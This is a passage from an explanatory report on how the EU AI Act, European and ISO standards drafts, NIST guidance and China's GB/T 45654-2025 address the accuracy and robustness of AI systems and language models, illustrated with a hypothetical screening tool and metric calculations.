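Even within the listed uses, a provider can claim an exception by arguing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document that argument and register the system. A system that profiles people, which broadly means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, never qualifies. A tool that sorts job applications by date might therefore be exempt from the accuracy duty, but one that ranks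 the applicants would not be.

An amendment of July 2026 narrowed the product route. AI that only assists users or improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Many chatbots in regulated products will therefore probably fall outside the duty. The amendment also lets the Commission limit the accuracy rules for some products where existing product law gives at least equivalent protection.

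### What the Act asks of general-purpose models

A language model that can draft poems, answer medical questions and write software has no single intended purpose against which to judge its accuracy. The Act covers such models in a separate chapter. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for AI systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for general-purpose models apply however the models are eventually used.

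Article 53 has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, although providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must document the model, including its testing and results, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also provide separate documentation to companies that build systems on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. None of these duties requires a model's answers to be accurate, so a provider could comply with the documentation duty by truthfully recording that its model answered 40% of test questions wrongly.

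Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with comparable impact. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model by standardised methods, try to provoke failures, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack.

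Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show how they meet both articles. An appendix to its safety and security chapter lists model traits that can give rise to systemic risk, including a tendency to "hallucinate" and a lack of performance reliability. Developers that follow the Code must consider these traits when they identify such risks.

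A developer need not publish a hallucination rate or keep one below a limit. The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary factual error is not on the list and becomes relevant only if it could contribute to harm on a very large scale, as it might if a widely used model gave the same dangerous medical advice to millions of people. The recitals to the July amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), say that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a developer has complied with the Act.

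| Provision | Who must comply | What it asks about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reach an appropriate level and declare it, with the metrics |
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Document test results, capabilities and limitations |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, and treat inaccuracy as a possible source of systemic risk |

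### How a general-purpose model comes under Article 15

Article 15 usually becomes relevant to a general-purpose model when a company builds the model into a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. That company is the provider of the system and must meet Article 15, although it did not train the model and cannot inspect its inner workings. A model developer that builds its own hiring tool has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

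The Act requires the developer to give the firm some of the information it needs. Under Article 53, the documentation must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the model's tasks, architecture and input formats, but not its error rates. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, goes further by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

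Changing a model's purpose can also bring it under Article 15. If an employer licenses an ordinary office chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the system high-risk, so the employer becomes its provider and takes on the accuracy duty. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the employer sufficient technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

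The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers are not to turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the terms of use may be enough. An employer that ignored this restriction would have to declare an accuracy level without the provider's help. It could still measure the error rate by grading the chatbot's output on a sample of applications, which requires no access to the model's internals. But it would have little basis for explaining the errors or predicting when they might increase.

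### Dates and penalties

The accuracy rules in Article 15 do not apply to any provider yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The information duties in Article 25 follow the same timetable.

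The rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without a declared accuracy level. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. Whether the rules apply to older products built on language models will largely depend on whether replacing the model with a newer one counts as a significant design change. Regulators have good reason to treat it as one, because it can alter the error rate more than any other change to the product.

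Providers that break the accuracy or declaration duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. The amendment kept these amounts but extended the lower-amount rule to somewhat larger firms and added fines for failing to pass information down the AI value chain. Providers of general-purpose models face the same 3% ceiling for breaches of their own duties.

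National authorities will enforce the rules for most high-risk systems. If one company developed both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office usually has sole responsibility. It can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

### COMPL-AI: an early attempt to turn the Act into tests

In October 2024, Guldimann and colleagues published their COMPL-AI test results for 12 language models. Nine were openly available, including several versions of Llama and Mistral, and the others were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each benchmark gave a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers averaged these scores, first for each technical requirement and then for broader principles such as transparency.

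GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and two small models shared the lowest, 0.72. Fairness scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.68. Every model scored 1 for protecting private data, because the available benchmarks could not detect memorised personal information in any of them. Every model scored 0 for traceability, because none had a built-in watermark. The researchers found no adequate test for explainability, partly because the Act requires only an "appropriate" degree of it, the same word Article 15 uses for accuracy.

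For the duty to declare accuracy, COMPL-AI used well-known general tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and coding. These tests were reasonable for comparing models, but they do not match the requirement in Article 13 to declare how accurate a system is for its intended purpose. A score on general-knowledge questions is little evidence of how often a hiring tool misreads a diploma. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models without access to the other components of a system.

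The study shows that engineers can turn some of the Act's requirements into repeatable tests. Its scores cannot support the firm conclusion in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) that none of the models fully complied with the Act. The Act sets no pass mark, many of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Guldimann and colleagues warn that their assessments have no legal force.

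The researchers hoped to inform the Code of Practice, which came out nine months later. The Code calls for documentation and risk assessments but does not prescribe a set of benchmarks. European standards bodies are now mainly responsible for detailed methods for testing high-risk systems.

### What a regulator could check

A regulator can check a declared level of accuracy by running its own test. Suppose the hiring firm tests its tool on 1,000 qualifications and declares that it extracts 95% of them correctly. A regulator then draws its own random sample of 1,000 from the same kinds of application and finds that the tool gets 92% right. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a three-point gap. The firm may have tested badly, or its customers may now receive different kinds of application, but in either case it has to explain the difference or correct the declaration.

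It is much harder to decide whether 95% is appropriate. The regulator could compare the tool with rival products or human recruiters, or consider the harm that a 5% error rate causes. These approaches may give different answers, and the Act endorses only the comparison with rival products, through its reference to the state of the art. A tool that ranks applicants no better than chance is clearly not accurate enough, but in less extreme cases a regulator without a common benchmark has no firm basis for rejecting a provider's own judgement.

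One defence of the Act's vague wording is that scores on factual tests such as SimpleQA Verified have risen so quickly that a 50% minimum written into the Act in 2024 would already be meaningless for leading models. Another is that a single number would suit some uses badly, because an error rate that is tolerable in sorting applications could be disastrous in a medical device. Setting numbers for each use outside the Act, and updating them, could address both problems. Until someone does so, the duty to declare accuracy will probably matter more in practice than the duty to be accurate.

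### Anna Berg under the AI Act

Article 15 does not apply to the chatbot that told a user that Anna Berg had a fraud conviction, because it is a general assistant and answering questions about people is not in itself one of the listed high-risk uses. If the company trained the model, its duties as a model developer concern documentation and perhaps systemic risk, but one false statement about one accountant is not a systemic risk. Neither the repetition on day 20 nor the start of the new rules in December 2027 changes this.

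Suppose instead that it is 2028, and Berg applies for a job with an employer whose screening tool uses the same model to flag applicants with criminal convictions. (Data protection law restricts such checks.) This tool is high-risk. Its provider tested it on 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 had convictions. The tool flagged 90 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 without convictions. It was therefore right about 9,891 applicants, and its provider declares an accuracy of 98.9%.

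The figure is true, but 52% of the people the tool flagged had no conviction, and an employer would learn far more from that share. Because the provider must declare "relevant" metrics and explain in the technical file why they are suitable, a regulator has grounds to insist on the 52% figure. Wrongly labelling someone a criminal is also a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights, so the provider should have dealt with it before selling the tool. If Berg reports the error and the provider doesn't investigate how common such errors are, the provider may breach its duty to keep managing risks.

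If the provider has done all this, the tool can comply with the Act and still be wrong about her. The Act would entitle her to ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affected her. She might learn of the false conviction that way, but Article 15 would not entitle her to have the error corrected.

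## The EU AI Act: robustness against errors and attacks

The accuracy level in a system's instructions describes how often the system is right under test conditions. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires robustness (paragraph 4), which is the ability to keep performing when something goes wrong by accident, and cybersecurity (paragraph 5), which is the ability to keep performing when someone tries to make the system fail. Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest.

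If the hiring tool misreads 5% of ordinary applications, that is its error rate. If it misreads far more when applicants use an unusual layout, it lacks robustness. If an applicant manipulates the ranking by planting text in her CV, the tool has a cybersecurity problem. An employer who sees only a wrong ranking may be unable to tell which of the three has happened.

### Errors, faults and feedback loops

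Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. *Recital 75* gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside set boundaries. The hiring tool could, for instance, send an application to a recruiter if it is written in a language the provider never tested.

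AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives another example in a non-binding guide. An employer's system ranks staff for promotion, but some employees' records are incomplete because a data source failed. AESIA suggests that the system flag everyone with less information than average and produce a second ranking that estimates the missing values from colleagues' data. Flagging is safer because an estimate based on colleagues may be wrong about the employee.

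Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops. Suppose the hiring tool retrains itself every month on recruiters' decisions, and recruiters mostly interview the people it ranks highest. The tool is then learning from its own rankings, and an early mistake about foreign diplomas could become permanent.

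Many systems built on language models don't learn after release. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that these systems can still have feedback loops, because their output can affect their later inputs. For example, a false answer might end up on a web page that the system's search tool later retrieves. Paragraph 4 does not mention these loops, but Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to address them under the general accuracy duty.

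### Deliberate manipulation

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker might corrupt the training data (data poisoning) or a pretrained component (model poisoning), write inputs designed to cause mistakes (adversarial examples), or extract confidential information. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The paragraph also lists "model flaws", which Nolte and colleagues consider vague. They suggest reading the term as flaws that let someone exploit weaknesses specific to AI.

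The division between accidents and attacks also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts both as threats to cybersecurity. The AI Act still accepts certificates under that law as evidence of compliance with its own, narrower cybersecurity duty, and Nolte and colleagues expect this to cause confusion. Recital 77 of the AI Act is clearer about a separate EU regulation on the security of digital products. Compliance with that regulation can satisfy the cybersecurity duty, but the accuracy and robustness duties still apply, so a provider can't use it as proof that a hiring tool can handle unusual CVs.

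### How strict the duties are

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by reading paragraph 4 as the specific content of the general principle in paragraph 1, so a level of robustness is appropriate only if the system is as resilient as possible. On their reading, the robustness duty is slightly stricter than the cybersecurity duty, which requires only that systems be "resilient". They think the difference makes sense because providers have more control over their own systems' faults than over attackers. The difference may not matter much in practice, since providers can take the intended purpose and the state of the art into account, balance robustness against other requirements, and leave an acceptable residual risk.

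Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither term. Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistency could mean low variance in accuracy or robustness over time. A tool that scores 95% every month would then be more consistent than one that alternates between 91% and 99%, even though both have the same average. Some variation is unavoidable, and they want technical standards to specify how much is acceptable. Variance alone would be a poor test because a tool that steadily improved from 91% to 99% would also look inconsistent, while a regulator has more reason to worry about falls below the declared level.

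"Lifecycle" might mean only the system's operation, or everything from design to decommissioning. The broader reading is awkward because the Act generally exempts systems from its requirements during development. Nolte and colleagues propose that providers consider robustness from the design stage, even though the system has to meet the standard only later. This is sensible for language models, because a provider that first tests a model on unusual wordings just before release may have no time to replace it.

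### General-purpose models have a security duty but no robustness duty

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. The testing is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks, so developers do not have to look for every prompt wording that produces a wrong date. Recital 114 allows the developer's own staff or independent outsiders to do the testing. Developers must also provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

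Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty to make these models robust against accidental problems, such as noisy input or a change in the kind of questions people ask. They suggest that the omission may result from political negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models. The voluntary Code of Practice, which came after their paper, only partly fills the gap by listing unreliable performance as a possible source of systemic risk. They also ask whether "adequate" security is a lower standard than the "appropriate" security that high-risk systems must have. It probably isn't, because the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both.

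Suppose the chatbot says Anna Berg has a fraud conviction when a user asks about her "criminal record", but not when the user asks whether she has "ever been convicted". This instability breaches neither article, because the chatbot is not high-risk and the model's developer has no robustness duty. The same instability in the 2028 screening tool would fall under paragraph 4. If someone had planted false articles about her to mislead the tool, paragraph 5 would apply.

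### Testing the robustness of a language model

To test robustness, an examiner changes something that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes. The table gives five such tests for a hiring tool that has to find out whether an applicant has a nursing degree.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Ask whether she "holds a degree in nursing" and then whether she "graduated as a nurse" |
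| Irrelevant detail | Add a paragraph about her hobbies |
| Repetition | Ask the identical question five times |
| Change of language | Ask in Polish about the same application |
| Misleading context | Add a recruiter's note that wrongly describes her as a pharmacist |

The last test requires a decision about what accuracy means for the product. A tool that summarises the whole file should report the note's contents, whereas a tool that extracts qualifications from the application should ignore the note.

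In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied several such tests to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded it five ways, simulated tool failures, and changed the format of the data. Their robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1.

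Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording caused more problems for many of them, although the newest models did somewhat better. Results also varied between identical runs. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores across tasks. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. One that fails every time scores a perfect 1, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

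### Two true scores for the same model

Suppose an examiner asks a model 1,000 questions, each in its original wording and four rewordings. The model answers 900 correctly in the original wording, but only 700 correctly in all five versions.

| Number of questions | Result |
|---|---|
| 700 | Right in all five wordings |
| 200 | Right in the original and wrong in one rewording (50 for each rewording) |
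| 50 | Wrong in the original and right in all four rewordings |
| 50 | Wrong in all five wordings |

The provider could declare an accuracy of 90%, the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording, or 70%, the share answered correctly in every wording. Both figures are true, and Article 15 does not specify which to use.

Some robustness scores would not reveal the difference. In this example, whether the model is right depends on the wording for 250 of the 1,000 questions, but its gains and losses cancel out, so it gets exactly 900 right with the original wording and with each rewording. The ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use would therefore be a perfect 1. *RoParQ* (2025) measures the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, which would be zero.

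The 90% figure suits a user who asks one question in her own words and wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. The 70% figure matters more for the hiring tool, since two applicants with the same degree should not get different results because they described it differently. As with the choice of metric for the screening tool, a regulator could reasonably ask for the lower figure, or for both.

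Real models show the same pattern. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the older model GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% with the original wording and 73.7% on average across wordings. It answered 58.5% of the questions correctly in every wording and 85.7% correctly in at least one. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering were generally more stable, though none was fully stable on these questions.

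Such results depend on whether the rewordings keep the meaning. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and the checkers judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset. These rates are good, but even a few faulty rewordings matter when a model has to answer every version correctly. If 5% of rewordings changed the meaning, about 19% of questions with four rewordings would have at least one faulty version. A stricter check with several judges did not change the study's conclusions.

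*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap, but its evidence is weaker. The small model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally written, but only 38.2% in every wording. No person checked the rewordings. In one example in the paper, Phi-4 was marked wrong for replying that it had insufficient information, but the printed extract leaves out the measurements needed to solve the problem, so the reply may have been right. The true figure for Phi-4 is therefore probably higher than 38.2%.

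The study gives better evidence on how many rewordings a test needs. Among the problems whose result changed in at least one rewording, one randomly chosen rewording revealed 30%, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. Adding wordings can only lower the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, or leave it unchanged. A provider that declares this share should therefore state how many wordings it used, because it could otherwise raise the share by using fewer.

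### Whether any finite test is enough

No test can cover every way of changing a text. If a question has 20 words and each has two acceptable substitutes, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to write it. AESIA acknowledges that passing a test on particular examples guarantees nothing about others. It recommends seeking guarantees for all valid inputs as well, but this requires defining which inputs are valid, which is very hard for free text.

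The Act requires systems to be as resilient "as possible" and accepts some residual risk, so arguably it does not demand such a guarantee. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that providers should adjust measures such as robustness to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend stricter requirements for systems that act without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable without that check.

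This answers the objection for accidents. A provider can draw a random sample of the wordings that real users type and estimate how often the system fails on them, with the usual margin of error. It can also set the system to stop or call a person when an input looks unfamiliar. The Act still does not indicate how much testing is enough, so a regulator would struggle to object to a provider that tested five rewordings per question if its competitors did the same.

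Sampling helps much less against attacks, because attackers search for the inputs that work. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) ran a similar search for research. It trained a model to write rewordings that expose factual errors, and even the stronger models it tested gave wrong answers to some of them. A system that fails on one wording in a million may be robust enough for ordinary users but insecure if an attacker can find that wording and use it repeatedly. Providers therefore also need the measures in paragraph 5 for detecting and responding to attacks after release.

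## Standards and official tests that try to put numbers on accuracy

The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems choose how to measure accuracy, how much to test and what error rate to accept. European standards bodies are responsible for filling in the details. In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance on measurement. Only China's national standard sets fixed pass rates for chatbots, and factual accuracy makes up very little of what it scores.

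### What a harmonised standard does

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of making, testing or describing something. It becomes a harmonised standard in EU law when a European standards organisation writes it at the European Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, but AI systems developed in accordance with one receive a legal presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

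If such an accuracy standard exists and the firm selling the hiring tool follows it, a regulator must assume that the tool meets the accuracy requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A rival that tests its tool another way can also comply, but it must persuade the regulator that its method is good enough.

CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that around 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, including representatives of consumers, workers and small firms.

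The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that a standard covers. An annex to the standard, usually called Annex ZA, lists these requirements, as in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging. Following a standard doesn't guarantee that any particular answer from a model is correct, and the presumption doesn't extend to other laws, such as defamation law.

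### The delayed standard on accuracy

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC lists accuracy and robustness as separate items. The Commission set a deadline of April 2025 and later moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures, including a small drafting group for the six most delayed drafts, to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

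At that point, a single draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness. A comment period on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. This was an early round, before the public enquiry in which national bodies comment on a mature draft.

The committee then divided the document. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards body, listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, with transparency numbered 18229-2. Accuracy is now part 4 and robustness part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the accuracy part gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and no draft. DIN opened its robustness project the same day. It still lists part 2 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness",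 although the summary below is entirely about transparency.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German edition of the draft published in August 2026 |
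| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Registered, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Registered, no draft listed |
| prEN 18281 | Measuring computer vision | Public enquiry from March to May 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Measuring language processing | Comment period from September to November 2026 |

Splitting the document probably let the committee move ahead with logging and oversight without waiting for agreement on accuracy. As a result, accuracy is among the subjects furthest from a finished standard, even though the Act treats it as a basic requirement. The first standard to appear in support of the Act, which CEN and CENELEC (2026) announced in July, covers a company's internal quality procedures.

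The accuracy standard may well miss the start of the high-risk rules on 2 December 2027. CEN's computer vision draft, *Artificial Intelligence*, went to enquiry on 19 March 2026 and is due to be published on 3 March 2027, almost a year later. On the same timetable, an accuracy standard would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be ready in time, and the Commission would still have to cite it in the Official Journal. Providers might therefore have to comply with Article 15 for some months without a presumption of conformity.

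The accuracy part is unlikely to set a general pass mark. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. It may instead resemble the draft on human oversight, whose headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) cover steps such as identifying risk scenarios, documenting the measures chosen, and testing whether staff trust the system's output too readily.

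### What the measurement drafts contain

Two other drafts explain how to measure accuracy for particular kinds of AI. The computer vision draft, prEN 18281, defines 39 evaluation methods or groups of methods and matches them to tasks such as detecting objects or generating images. It warns that a universal metric would give "misleading or even meaningless results". A company must choose a metric that suits the task and make every calculation fully reproducible.

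Some of its reporting rules cover choices that can change a score considerably. For example, a company that reports a calibration error must state how many confidence groups it used. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 70 right. With two groups, each has a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy, so the calibration error is 10 points. With one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the calibration error is zero.

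The draft's thresholds determine what counts as an error, not how many errors are acceptable. In object detection, for instance, a system draws a box around each object it finds. The evaluator divides the area this box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. The usual threshold is 0.5, so a box that scores 0.6 counts as correct. With a threshold of 0.7, the same box would be an error. The draft also gives typical ranges of values to help readers interpret scores, but these ranges are not requirements, and none of the draft's headings concerns a minimum score.

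The language processing draft, ISO/IEC 23282, comes from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and CEN and CENELEC are considering it as a European standard. Comments closed on 4 November 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026), a consultation page from Finland's standards body, SFS. The draft's scope is almost word for word the same as the vision draft's, covering how to select, implement and interpret evaluation methods. But the language draft is about twice as long and also covers evaluation by people, while the vision draft covers only automated methods.

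The table of contents in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists dozens of language tasks, from identifying a speaker to translating a document. Question answering takes up about two pages, and the requirements for test data and computing resources share one page. No heading mentions hallucination, abstention, calibration or minimum scores, although the sections on quality and error criteria may cover some of these. The standard offers chatbot providers many metrics but perhaps little help in choosing one that measures whether answers are true.

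Neither of the two measurement standards lists an Annex ZA in its contents, though the drafts on logging and human oversight both have one. This suggests that the measurement standards will supply methods for the accuracy standard and will not create a presumption of conformity by themselves. If so, a provider could calculate its F1 score exactly as the language standard requires and still have to show that the result was appropriate.

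### Metrics for fixed labels

The vision draft takes its definitions of accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from ISO/IEC 4213, the international standard on classification performance. Classification means assigning each input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "conviction" and "no conviction". The 2028 screening tool from Anna Berg's case is a classifier that flagged 90 of 100 applicants who had convictions and 99 of 9,900 who did not.

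| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all applicants labelled correctly | 9,891 ÷ 10,000 | 98.9% |
| Recall | Share of people with convictions whom the tool flagged | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who had convictions | 90 ÷ 189 | 47.6% |
| F1 | Combination of precision and recall | 2 × 90 ÷ (2 × 90 + 99 + 10) | 62.3% |
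| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares labelled correctly in the two groups | (90% + 99%) ÷ 2 | 94.5% |

The vision draft requires companies to correct for imbalance when one label is much more common than another, and it accepts balanced accuracy as one method. A similar rule for text would not necessarily help Berg. Standard definitions prevent a company from calculating a metric in its own way, but the company can still choose an unhelpful one. For example, the screening tool's balanced accuracy of 94.5% sounds excellent, even though its precision is below 50%.

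A chatbot's answers have no fixed set of labels, so an evaluator first has to decide whether an answer is right. The older automated methods in the language draft instead compare the answer with a reference text. ROUGE-1, for example, counts shared words. If the reference is "No court has convicted Anna Berg of fraud," the false answer "A court has convicted Anna Berg of fraud" shares seven of its eight words and scores 87.5%. The true answer "She has never been found guilty of fraud" shares three and scores 37.5%.

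Later methods handle paraphrase better. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so "convicted" and "found guilty" score as similar, and COMET is trained on human ratings of translations. But a text can closely match the reference and still be false, because one small word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Perplexity, which the draft also includes, measures how well a model predicts a text, so a familiar falsehood can score well. For factual questions, an evaluator still needs people or a capable grading model to judge what each answer claims.

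### Robustness standards and free text

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the technology behind language models. Part 2 explains how to prove robustness mathematically. With an image classifier, engineers can sometimes prove that no change in pixel brightness up to a certain size will alter the label. This works because brightness is a number, so "a small change" has a clear meaning. A small change is harder to define in text, because adding the word "not" reverses a claim, while rewording it completely may leave its meaning the same.

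Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is more useful for text because it relies on testing samples. The draft requires developers to describe the conditions in which the system will work and the disturbances it may face. They must measure how much performance drops under each disturbance and under meaningful combinations, then repeat the tests with fresh data once the system is in use.

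The draft distinguishes disturbances within the system's intended domain from those outside it. For speech recognition designed for the German of Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Testing on Austrian speakers doesn't commit the developer to serving them, but it shows users what would happen if Austrians used the system. The provider of a hiring tool could likewise treat unusual CV layouts as inside the domain and applications in an unsupported language as outside it.

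Developers must also set thresholds and justify them in their documentation, but the draft leaves the numbers to them. One firm could allow its tool to lose two percentage points of accuracy on reworded applications, and another could allow ten. Both could satisfy this requirement if they gave reasons.

Standards specifically for language models are at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC experts have prepared a working draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which covers assessing systems that answer text prompts with text. It will build on the language processing standard and include red teaming (adversarial testing). ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* was only a proposal in December 2025.

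### The American approach: guidance on measurement

NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary, and the agency has no power to fine a company for an inaccurate chatbot. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats it as the basis for the others. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable if it performs as required for a given time under given conditions. Accuracy is closeness to the true value or to a value accepted as true. The framework advises companies to report accuracy together with realistic test sets and details of the test method, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

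NIST's supplement on generative AI, AI 600-1 (2024), defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The term also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same conversation. This broad definition suits a list of risks, but a company that wanted to report a "confabulation rate" would have to measure failures of factuality, faithfulness and consistency separately.

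Two NIST documents from early 2026 deal directly with measurement. One, the draft AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators decide what they want to learn before choosing a benchmark.

AI 800-3, which concerns statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 900 of 1,000 benchmark questions right. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 90%, but that figure is only an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, with the usual sampling error. Evaluators who quote a margin of error without saying which accuracy it applies to can therefore make a result look more or less certain than it is.

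The document also recommends statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is. In a simple version, if *p* is the chance of a right answer,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. Evaluators can use such estimates to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or hard questions, but they still have to check that the formula behind them fits the data.

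None of this guidance requires a company to reach a particular score. It could still matter legally, because a court or regulator may look at published good practice to determine what a careful company would have done.

### China's pass rates

In April 2023, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, instead require providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. This duty applies to the provider's effort rather than to each statement, so one false answer is not in itself a breach.

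The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, adds numerical criteria. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but it matters in practice because providers must pass a security assessment before launching public chatbots. The tests follow a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and providers must write their own question banks.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
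|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

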